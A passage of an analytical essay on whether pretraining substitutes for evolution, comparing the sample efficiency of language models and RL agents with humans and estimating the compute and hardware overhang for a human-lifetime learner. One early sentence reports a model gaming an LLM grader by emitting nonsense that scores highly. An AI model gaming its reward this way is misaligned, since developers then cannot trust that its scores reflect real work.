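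If Byrnes is right, we can learn little about pretraining from the zebra. Its ability to run probably comes from the steering subsystem, and the part of its brain that learns could still start almost blank. Pretraining would then correspond to an animal's early life rather than its evolution, and developers would still need to supply the rewards.

Pretraining also provides some material for a reward function, since human text is full of judgements about what is good, but it doesn't yet provide a reward function that keeps working for a lifetime. AI companies have tried using language models to grade the steps of another model's work. As Mowshowitz summarises Karpathy's account, this works until the model being trained starts producing nonsense, such as "dhdhdhdh", that happens to get a high grade. Fixing one loophole leaves others. People also find ways to get rewards that evolution didn't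 intend, but most of them manage to learn for decades without their reward system breaking down.

### Learning from a prompt

Pretraining may also produce a new way of learning, called in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Amodei recalls giving an early model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern by doing a rough version of linear regression, the standard method for fitting a line to data, although it had never seen those figures before.

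Karpathy therefore distinguishes two products of pretraining, knowledge and the internal circuits that can learn and solve problems. He thinks the knowledge may even get in the way because models rely on it too much. He would like to remove much of it and keep the circuits, which he calls the cognitive core. Mowshowitz doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, since a person who knew far less would also think less well.

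The circuits are the best reply to Patel's objection. Pretraining is an outer loop that produces an inner loop of learning from the prompt, much as natural selection produced animals that learn. Nobody designed the inner loop. It appeared because the internet contains so many patterns that a model predicts better if it can pick up new ones from the prompt. Karpathy also recalls research in which a network trained on points from straight lines learned to do regression within its prompt. Its weights seemed to carry out something like gradient descent, the procedure people use to train networks.

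Patel compares this inner loop with training by how much information a model stores per token. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights store only about 0.07 bits per training token. When it processes a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, 35 million times as much. Patel wonders whether this is why models seem so much more intelligent within a conversation. The difference may explain why they recall a prompt in detail and their training only vaguely, but it is a poor measure of learning. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so most of the 320 kilobytes must be computed from information already in the model's weights.

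Byrnes thinks in-context learning is the wrong kind of learning to replace a brain's. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he argues that a model can only choose among the hypotheses available to it, and that the right one will often lie far outside that set, however long the prompt. A developer could build a system that keeps gathering data and updating the weights, but the ability to keep learning would then come from the training code, not from imitating people.

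The regression example is some evidence against him, because a general method can handle data that nobody has written down before. But it is an easy case, since fitting a line takes very few steps. Nobody has shown that a model can learn from a prompt what a person learns in several years at university. Amodei mentions prompts of a million tokens, which is roughly the number of words a person hears in a month. The model also loses what it has learned when the conversation ends, much like Pope's animals, unless someone saves the results.

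### A test that could settle it

If pretraining can stand in for evolution, a pretrained model should learn new skills from about as little data as a person needs. If pretraining has mainly supplied knowledge, the model will do well on tasks close to that knowledge but need a lot of data to learn other tasks.

Patel thinks the models fail this test. Even if catching up with evolution explains the trillions of tokens in pretraining, he says, it doesn't explain why a pretrained model needs so much more material than a person to learn one more skill. He asked Amodei why, if models can learn on the fly, companies build special training environments to teach them to use Slack.

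Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to teach every skill. He expects reinforcement learning on many tasks to produce an ability that carries over to others, as happened with pretraining on broader text. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text and didn't generalise well, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the internet.

That is plausible, but it changes what the test has to measure. If reinforcement learning also helps build the learner, then pretraining alone isn't a full substitute for evolution. Supporters of the analogy need to say at what point the substitute is complete. Otherwise they can count any amount of data a model needs as part of the substitute for evolution.

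The test also has to separate a head start from faster learning. A pretrained model may reach a target score after fewer examples simply because it started closer to that score. In experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network with initial weights from a genome started at 76% accuracy, while a randomly initialized one started at 10%. The network with the genome's weights then improved no faster than the random one had from the same accuracy. The researchers had expected it to learn faster.

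| Task | Random start | Prepared start |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, prepared on the same task | 10% correct before training | 76% correct before training, then the same rate of learning |
| House numbers, prepared on photographs | About 20 passes through the data | About one pass |
| Pictures of clothes, prepared on handwritten digits | Faster | Slightly slower |

The result on house numbers is encouraging for pretraining, because learning one task cut the training needed for another by a factor of about 20. The network generated from a genome did as well here as one that inherited all the original weights. The result on clothes is discouraging, because preparation on handwritten digits was so specific that the network seemed to have to unlearn it.

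The same study also trained a simulated cheetah to run. With random weights, it flailed in place at first, and after thousands of attempts it often learned to tumble or slide on its back. A cheetah with weights from a genome ran normally on its first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by half, it adapted within several hundred attempts, while one that had inherited a full set of trained weights took much longer because it first had to unlearn the tricks it had inherited. A language model also keeps all its trained weights, so this result gives some support to Karpathy's wish to remove knowledge, although a simulated cheetah with eight joints is very different from a language model.

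AlphaZero, which learned Go without seeing any human games, beat AlphaGo, which began by imitating them. Sutton's side takes this as a sign that human data holds a learner back. Karpathy replies that Go is a simple, closed world, more like a hard version of noughts and crosses than like ordinary life. AlphaZero could earn a reward from every game it won against itself, so it never faced the problem that stopped the Universe agents.

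These comparisons support a modest version of Karpathy's claim. Reinforcement learning can succeed from a prepared network where it would fail from a random one, and sometimes the prepared network also needs much less training. None of the comparisons shows a prepared network learning a wide range of new skills as efficiently as a person, so for now I would call pretraining a partial substitute for evolution.

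### What would be left to compute?

If pretraining fully substituted for evolution, AGI would need only the equivalent of one human lifetime of learning after it. That learning would take 10^24 FLOP, or 0.1% of a 10^27 FLOP training run. Even with Cotra's inefficiency factor of 1,000, it would only double the total. AGI would then need about as much computation as developers already use, and the evolution anchor would be irrelevant.

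The way reinforcement learning scales is a reason to doubt that the last stage will take only 10^24 FLOP. Amodei says that performance on a wide range of tasks rises with the logarithm of training time, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training by the same factor. A person's learning also slows down with practice, but for 10^24 FLOP to be enough, the learner would have to improve much faster than Amodei describes.

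If pretraining is only a partial substitute for evolution, the compute still needed depends on what is missing. Patel suspects it is a better learning algorithm. If so, the search for one could add almost nothing to the compute of the final training run or take as much compute as a million human lifetimes, depending on the size of each trial. Pretraining would reduce the compute for that search only if it made the trials shorter.

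If the missing part is a set of reward functions, much of the search might not need computers. Marblestone wants to map the whole mouse brain to see how its steering subsystem works. A good map could give developers some of evolution's results directly, though someone would still have to work out what the circuits do and adapt them to a machine.

Pretrained models could help with either search. Patel describes this as the AI companies' plan, in which they first automate AI research and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. In that case, a language model could help design an efficient learner like the one evolution produced without having to become one itself.

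## How close are today's systems to human sample efficiency?

The lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP is enough only for a learner about as sample-efficient as a person. Measured by word count, language models are far less efficient. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood, whereas frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He puts the difference at close to a millionfold.

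A million is the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Among models with published figures, Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as a person, and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, 200,000 times as many. Cotra's conversion gives a smaller gap because it is based on someone reading three tokens a second, without a break, for 32 years. At that rate, Llama 3.1's data would take about 5,000 such lifetimes to read.

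Neither count compares learners at equal skill. Language models learn law, medicine, dozens of human languages and most programming languages, which nobody does in one lifetime, so some of the extra data goes toward breadth. A model that only had to know what one adult knows could presumably learn from less data, but we can't tell how much less from the word counts.

### Does sensory experience make up the difference?

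Counting words may also be unfair because children learn from much more than words. The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes this argument in most detail. A child who hears the word "zebra" while looking at one already knows about animals and stripes, and only has to attach a label. A model trained on text has to work out what a zebra is from the company the word keeps. The essay's author estimates how much a child sees by the age of 12:

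1. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Judging by recordings from guinea pigs, each fibre carries around 10 bits a second.
2. Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second adds only about 20%. The total is 1.2×10^7 bits a second.
3. A child is awake for about 2×10^8 seconds in 12 years, which gives 2.4×10^15 bits.
4. A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, holds 1.6×10^14 bits.

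On these figures, the child has received 15 times as much information as the model. Patel's estimate of a person's sensory data is far lower. He thinks it would total tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, while 2.4×10^15 bits at 4 bits per token would be 600 trillion. Both are rough guesses, and the higher one surely overstates what a child can learn from, since most of what we see changes little from one minute to the next.

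Patel has a better argument that doesn't depend on the conversion. Blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on the essay and adds that vision probably accounts for over 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he hadn't double-checked the figure. If he is right, a blind child gets about 2.4×10^13 bits by age 12, a seventh of what the text corpus contains.

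The essay's author guesses instead that hearing, touch and the other senses would roughly double the visual total. A blind child would then still receive more data than any language model. But on that guess, blind people lose half of their sensory data without becoming less intelligent, so the quantity of data probably doesn't explain why people learn so quickly. How people get their data may matter more. Another commenter points out that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their mistakes, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next.

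### Would a bigger model close the gap?

Bigger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the human brain has more synapses than any language model has parameters. Some people therefore expect the gap to close as models grow. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted to DeepMind's training runs, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, allows a test of this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

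L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A and B set how much a shortage of parameters or data adds to the loss. The exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, set how quickly those two additions shrink as N and D grow.

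Suppose a developer has trained a compute-optimal model, meaning one whose parameter count (N) and amount of training data (D) give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The developer now wants to reach the same loss with less data and can use as many parameters as necessary.

1. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so at a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less data. The extra parameters lower the loss by α% of A/N^α, and the lost data raises it by β% of B/D^β. At the best split these changes cancel out, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
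2. It follows that A/N^α equals β/α times B/D^β. The two additions together therefore come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, or about 1.82 times the data term alone.
3. With unlimited parameters, A/N^α falls to zero. The developer can cut the data to a smaller amount, D′, until the data term has grown to fill the space: B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. Solving for the saving gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5.

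Patel rounds this to ten. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens would fall to about 1.8 trillion, which is still 9,000 times what a person hears and reads.

A model the size of the brain would save less data than an infinitely large one. Patel supposes that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters and the brain has 100 trillion synapses, and counts each synapse as one parameter. Under the scaling law, this twentyfold increase in N cuts the data needed by a factor of about 4.5. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats the brain's size as one of the main reasons people need so little data, but by this law it accounts for very little of the 75,000-fold gap.

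The factor of 8.5 applies only to compute-optimal models. Developers often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. These models have more to gain from extra parameters. Equal loss also doesn't always mean equal skill, since one model can predict text slightly worse than another and still reason as well.

The larger limitation is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to one family of neural networks, trained mostly on text that wasn't repeated. A different kind of learner could have a much higher β, and its data requirements would then fall much faster. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That seems right, but the formula can't be used to work out the shape of that curve or how to build a system that follows it. The formula also doesn't cover training many times on the same text, which researchers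 have had to test directly.

### Learning from a child's supply of text

BabyLM is an annual contest to train the best language model on 100 million words or fewer, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. A smaller track allows 10 million. Since 2025 the organisers have limited entries to ten passes over the data, partly because no child hears the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some models trained on about as many words as a child encounters did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, a test of grammar. For each pair of nearly identical sentences, a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. A present-day network can therefore learn a good deal of English grammar from that many words.

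The models did worse on almost everything that depends on meaning. They scored lower than people on GLUE, a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In related work by Askari and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

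Progress from year to year is also slow. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while versions of the previous year's winner scored up to 63.0. In the 10-million-word track, the new winner was ahead by one point. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text first, but changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better. Using more computation made little difference to scores in either track.

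Perhaps the most important result is that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little data. The organisers had hoped to test the models with prompts alone. They cite earlier research in which the circuits responsible for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 12 times Patel's figure for a whole childhood. A language model therefore seems to need several childhoods' worth of text before it starts to learn from a prompt.

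#### Unlimited computation, limited text

The contest allows only ten passes over the data, but a developer with a human lifetime's worth of computation could make more. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well models could do with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of training data, the same as Patel's figure for a person.

Just repeating the text soon stopped working. After too many passes, the models had memorised it and became worse at predicting new text. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Two changes helped:

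- **Stronger weight decay.** Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero during training, which makes memorising harder. The largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. With this setting, bigger models were better again, but the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43 however big they got.
- **Ensembles.** The team trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters each already beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

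With both changes, Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. They got this figure by extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models. But a developer wouldn't have to run a huge ensemble after training, because the team trained one small model to copy eight others and kept 83% of the benefit. The gain was larger when they trained an existing model further on mathematical text. An ensemble using 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold improvement.

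In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the network after every two passes through the text, trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before, and combined the copies into an ensemble. They estimated that, after 960 passes in total, the ensemble was 12.9 times as data-efficient as a standard recipe. Kim's team used a different baseline, so 12.9 isn't necessarily better than their 5.17. The ensemble answered only 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science.

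By the usual formula, those 960 passes took about 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the unadjusted lifetime anchor. A developer willing to spend a full lifetime's computation on a child's supply of text could therefore do a thousand times more with it. The trouble is finding a useful way to do so:

- **More passes.** *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes were nearly as good as new text, after which the gains faded quickly. In experiments by Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, single models were at their best after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then got worse.
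- **More models.** Yang's team also found that four models together beat one model of twice the width for the same computation. Averaging removes the errors that differ from model to model, but not the ones that all of them make because they read the same limited text.
- **More computation per word.** Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, ran each word through the same layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters. With about 10 million words, 16 repetitions raised the average score to 46.2, from 45.1 for the best ordinary model. More repetitions made it slightly worse.

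These methods may also be hard to use at the frontier. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) favours small batches of text when data repeats, which means more sequential training steps. It extrapolates that training a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text to near the best stopping point could take over 20 years.

A fivefold gain makes 200 million tokens worth about 1 billion, and a thirteenfold gain makes 100 million worth about 1.3 billion. Even GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so these methods leave a gap of at least about 200-fold. Multiplying these gains by the factor of 8.5 from the scaling law would double-count, because Kim and colleagues already assume an infinitely large model.

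### Two hours of Atari

Reinforcement learning has come much closer to human sample efficiency, at least in simple video games. The standard test, Atari 100k, gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. As *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains, this is 1.85 hours of play, about as long as a person would need to become reasonably good. Researchers then put every game on one scale:

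score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

An agent that acts at random gets 0, and one that matches the human player gets 1.

Two lines of work have reached human level on this scale. EfficientZero, a descendant of DeepMind's MuZero, learns a model of the game and plans ahead with it. Its 2024 version, EfficientZero V2, has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and was still the state of the art in mid-2025. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") uses a large network and no planning. It learns from each stored experience several times and regularly resets part of the network so that it doesn't get stuck on its early experience.

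In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) averaged the estimates of five BBF networks, which raised the score (excluding the top and bottom quarters of results) from 0.84 to 0.96. A single network about as large as the five together scored only 0.72, so, as with text, an ensemble helped but a bigger network alone made performance worse. The ensemble used eight times as much computation as one BBF network. The team compared it only with versions of BBF, in a setting that used less computation than BBF's best, so the result isn't a new record.

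EfficientZero V2's averages hide enormous differences between games. These approximate figures come from *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The agent beats the human player in 15 of the 26 games, mostly ones that reward quick reactions with frequent points. It does badly where points are rare or the player has to explore a large map. The test also favors machines because its designers chose games that don't require advanced exploration or memory.

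In another respect, the test favors people, because the agent starts from random weights while a person already knows that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by redrawing a platform game so that objects no longer looked like what they were. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 to finish the redrawn one. A learning agent, tested on a smaller related game, was largely unaffected by most of the changes because it didn't rely on prior knowledge of the objects.

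Part of the human advantage in a new game therefore comes from prior knowledge rather than faster learning. This makes the Atari results more impressive, but it doesn't make the lifetime anchor more plausible, because that estimate has to cover the childhood in which a person acquired the knowledge. Nobody has yet built an agent that acquires such general knowledge from a childhood's worth of experience and then learns new games as people do.

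Atari benchmarks also count only real play as experience. EfficientZero V2 learns more from each step by imagining the results of different actions and replaying old experience. Byrnes objects that people can't add practice this way without losing real experience, since someone replaying a memory isn't attending to the world. His accounting is right for the lifetime anchor, because its 10^24 FLOP includes everything the brain does, even daydreaming, and an agent's imagined practice also uses computation. The essay's author, who is much more optimistic about present methods, agrees that most known ways to save data require more computation.

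### How many games does superhuman play take?

DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

Someone who played ten games of Go every day for 30 years would play about 110,000. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used 45 times as many, and its 40-day run more than 260 times as many. The program also ran 1,600 simulations before each move, so it examined far more positions than it played. Some of those games took it beyond human skill, so it would have needed fewer to reach professional level. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the program could generate games by playing itself as often as its computers allowed. An agent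 that needed 45 human careers' worth of experience to learn to manage a company would need another source for that experience.

AlphaStar needed even more experience to learn StarCraft II. The essay estimates that it trained on 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then played against copies of itself for another 13,300 years. That is roughly 400 lifetimes of 32 years. Cotra's figure was 10,000 lifetimes, so unless she counted experience differently, one of the two estimates is badly off. The lower one would support the lifetime anchor. A learner that ran at the brain's speed and needed as much experience as AlphaStar would require about 4×10^26 FLOP instead of 10^28. The same method gives about 10^26 FLOP for GPT-3's data, so an inefficiency factor of 200 would fit the two examples better than 1,000.

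### What does it take to add one more skill?

Patel argues that pretrained models learn new skills inefficiently, and he bases this largely on what AI companies buy. They hire experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes for each kind of work, and he says a single skill takes at least hundreds of experts. The job listings are narrow. Some are for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork. The firms that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year.

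Language models also practise much more than students do. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and training favours those that scored above the group's average. The models also train on far more problems than a student does.

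Patel takes the speed at which competitors catch up as further evidence that data drives progress. Epoch AI found that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. He reasons that rivals can copy data through a model's public interface but can't copy training tricks that way. This evidence is suggestive at best, because tricks also spread through published papers and through people who change jobs.

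Models need much less data to learn a new skill when it is close to what they already know. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that a frontier model can read the documentation for an unfamiliar programming interface once and then use it correctly. People aren't much faster. Companies use the hundreds of experts when they want reliable performance on work that pretraining covered thinly. A fair measure of sample efficiency would have to include both cases.

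#### Learning to drive

Driving is the best-known example of the gap. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even after counting the teenager's previous 16 years of life.

His range is about right for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long as the 16-year-old has been awake. Waymo's 200 million miles would take about 7 million hours at that speed, or about 70 times as long, though Waymo has also trained on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are only a loose guide to training data, since a company needn't train on every uneventful mile.

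The essay attributes much of this to the size of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than that. A small network needs more data to make up for its size.

Byrnes replies that the problem would remain even if the car had a supercomputer. Nobody can take a general learning algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If somebody could, he argues, they would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. The author concedes that a few ideas are still missing, but gives about a 60% chance that a much larger system related to EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could match a human driver.

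Two years of driving is about 17,500 hours, well within a lifetime, so if that guess is right, the lifetime anchor looks reasonable for a skill like driving. Byrnes's objection is the stronger of the two for now, because the scaling law for language models suggests that larger models need about a tenth as much data, and Tesla would need to cut its data by a factor of thousands.

### Does it matter, if one model serves everyone?

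AI companies can tolerate inefficient learning because they train a model once and then run as many copies as they like. Suppose it costs $1 billion to gather data for a set of office skills and train a model on it, and customers use the model ten billion times. Training then adds ten cents to the cost of each use. A learner a thousand times more efficient would save the company nearly all of the $1 billion, but customers would hardly notice the difference.

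Patel acknowledges a counterargument to his own position. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing a decent one would never finish training, and even if they did, they could work on only one project at a time. A model can do all that reading in months and work on millions of projects at once. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also concludes that models could stay a hundred times less data-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate jobs quickly.

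Spreading the cost of a large training run over billions of uses makes the run worth paying for, so poor sample efficiency need not keep AI from being useful. But the run still takes just as many FLOP, so this argument doesn't support the lifetime anchor. If AGI arrives this way, the anchor's estimate of 10^24 FLOP will have been irrelevant.

The answer also works only for skills that many customers share. Patel expects more data to be enough for common office tasks, but he thinks many jobs, including software engineering, continually involve problems unlike anything in the training set. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026. A new employee learns how a particular company works from a few months of meetings and mistakes. An AI developer can't hire hundreds of experts on that company or have a model attempt its last merger a thousand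 times. An AI that had to learn such a job from its own experience would need something close to a person's sample efficiency, however many customers shared the cost of its training.

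## How much hardware is already waiting if a lifetime's compute is enough?

A hardware overhang exists when there is far more computing hardware than a newly found algorithm needs. This can happen when companies buy chips for one kind of program and somebody then finds another that needs much less compute. Anyone who invented a learner as efficient as a child's brain wouldn't have to wait for more computers.

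One way to measure the overhang is to divide a training run's compute by the 10^24 FLOP in a human lifetime. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP equals 500 lifetimes, and a run of 10^27 FLOP, the outside guess for the largest models of 2026, equals 1,000. But if Cotra's inefficiency factor of 1,000 is right, training a single AGI would take all 10^27 FLOP, and a developer would need one of the biggest budgets in the industry.

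### What one lifetime costs

Cotra's prices put 10^24 FLOP at about $10 million in 2019. Today the sum looks roughly like this:

1. At 40% of its full speed, an Nvidia H100 performs about 8×10^14 FLOP/s.
2. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes about 350,000 chip-hours.
3. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, which is an assumed price, the bill is about $1 million.

Buying the chips gives a somewhat lower figure. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $25,000, so ten would cost $250,000, plus electricity, servers and a building. They would supply a lifetime's compute in four years. Byrnes noted in 2023 that eight A100s, the previous generation, rented for less than $10 an hour. Together they perform about 10^15 FLOP/s in practice, so a lifetime's compute then cost at most $2.8 million.

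According to Epoch AI, AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, which would cut the cost of a lifetime's compute by a third each year.

With the factor of 1,000, a lifetime's compute costs about $1 billion, which a few companies can still afford. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at a little under $10 billion. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion in about nine days. Without the factor, a lifetime's compute costs about $1 million, which Anthropic spends in about 13 minutes.

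### How many brains could the world's chips run?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. Computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so the total should be near 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. At 8×10^14 FLOP/s each, these would together perform about 3×10^22 FLOP/s.

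| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Brains running at once | Lifetimes' worth of FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 320 million | 28,000 |
| 10^15 | 32 million | 2,800 |
| 10^17 | 320,000 | 28 |

The last column counts computation only. It doesn't mean that any one learner could grow up in a day.

These figures overstate the compute available. An "H100-equivalent" compares chips by their theoretical peak speed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can differ. The total also includes chips that customers have received but not yet switched on, and nearly all the working chips are in use for other work. No developer could use more than a fraction of them, but one with 1% of the total could still run 320,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

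### Could one gaming card run a human-level mind?

Byrnes thinks the overhang is so large that a home computer might be enough to run an AGI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run at human speed an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. This estimate doesn't include the compute needed to train the AGI.

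On compute, the case is short. Byrnes's upper bound for the brain is 10^14 FLOP/s, and the card performs 8.3×10^13.

Memory is harder. At one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, a mind would take up 100 terabytes, and the card holds 24 gigabytes. Byrnes argues that a brain stores much less than this:

1. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and he guesses that it would still know 100 times as much as any person about things like grammar, insects and celebrity gossip. A person's share of that knowledge would then be about 1 gigabyte.
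2. Roughly 10% of the cortex stores knowledge of this kind.
3. The whole cortex therefore stores about 10 gigabytes. That is the same as memorising 100 bits every second for 25 years, which seems high to him if anything.

This works out to one bit per thousand synapses. Byrnes's explanation is that synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

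Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books might compress to only 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes says the correction hardly changes his conclusion, but 100 gigabytes would fill more than four of these cards unless most of it stayed in the PC's slower main memory.

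The card also has to read what it stores fast enough. Its memory bandwidth is 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, or 100 gigabytes ten times. Byrnes thinks this is plenty because people don't search everything they know with each thought. Most memories seem to stay unused until something prompts them. For example, someone can look at a painting without noticing that it resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing.

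Few forecasters were this optimistic. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that, five years after the first demonstration of a human-level AGI, running one would take 3×10^17 FLOP/s, about 3,600 times what the card can do. Byrnes suspected that the forecasters assumed there would be no important new algorithms, or had in mind a less capable AGI that developers could build by brute force.

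The claim matters to him partly because it undercuts an argument about timing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that an early AGI would be safer in one respect, since less hardware would be available for it to use. If a gaming PC is enough for AGI, the world already has far too much hardware for an early AGI to bring that benefit.

### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written about the efficiency of brains and chips, agrees that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second, but denies that a card rated at 10^14 FLOP/s can do the same work.

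A graphics card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies one large matrix by another, because it can then use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A single mind having one thought at a time multiplies a matrix of weights by a single list of signals, so the card uses each weight once before fetching the next. By Cannell's estimate, this takes about one byte of memory traffic per operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can supply 10^12. Running one brain would therefore take about 100 cards. Byrnes reports that Cannell's figure for training an AGI is about 1,000, again because of memory rather than compute.

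Estimates based on storage give similar numbers. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 100 data-centre chips with 100 gigabytes each, or of more than 400 gaming cards. Another commenter on Byrnes's post assumes one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses. On that count, 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but holding the weights would take 850.

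Byrnes answers that a good program could compress most of this away. Cannell replies that compact programs are rarely fast. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very few numbers, but it has to use all of them to compute a single point, whereas a much bigger table needs only a few steps. Compressing the brain's synapses would similarly save memory but require more computation.

GPT-3 is a partial test of whether compactness requires more computation, since it is much more compact than a brain. Byrnes compares one forward and backward pass through GPT-3, at 3×10^11 FLOP, with a tenth of the cortex working for 0.3 seconds, at 3×10^12 FLOP. If each amounts to about one thought, GPT-3 uses a tenth as much computation per thought. By Cannell's figures, the two use roughly the same amount. Nobody knows whether a pass through GPT-3 corresponds to a thought, so both comparisons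 are weak evidence, but neither suggests that GPT-3 needs much more computation because it is compact.

Cannell's argument is stronger for learning. He thinks the brain's huge number of synapses lets it learn language from at least 100 times less data than GPT-3. Byrnes partly accepts that learning needs spare capacity. In a second correction to his post, he says a learner probably has to track a vast number of hypotheses, nearly all false, in case one starts to look right. He thinks a mind seldom needs this extra capacity once it is trained. An AGI in training would need it, so Cannell's 1,000 cards look like the safer figure for the lifetime anchor. If that figure is right, one gaming PC could not train an AGI, but a small company might be able to afford the cards, which would cost about $1.6 million at the RTX 4090's launch price of about $1,600 each.

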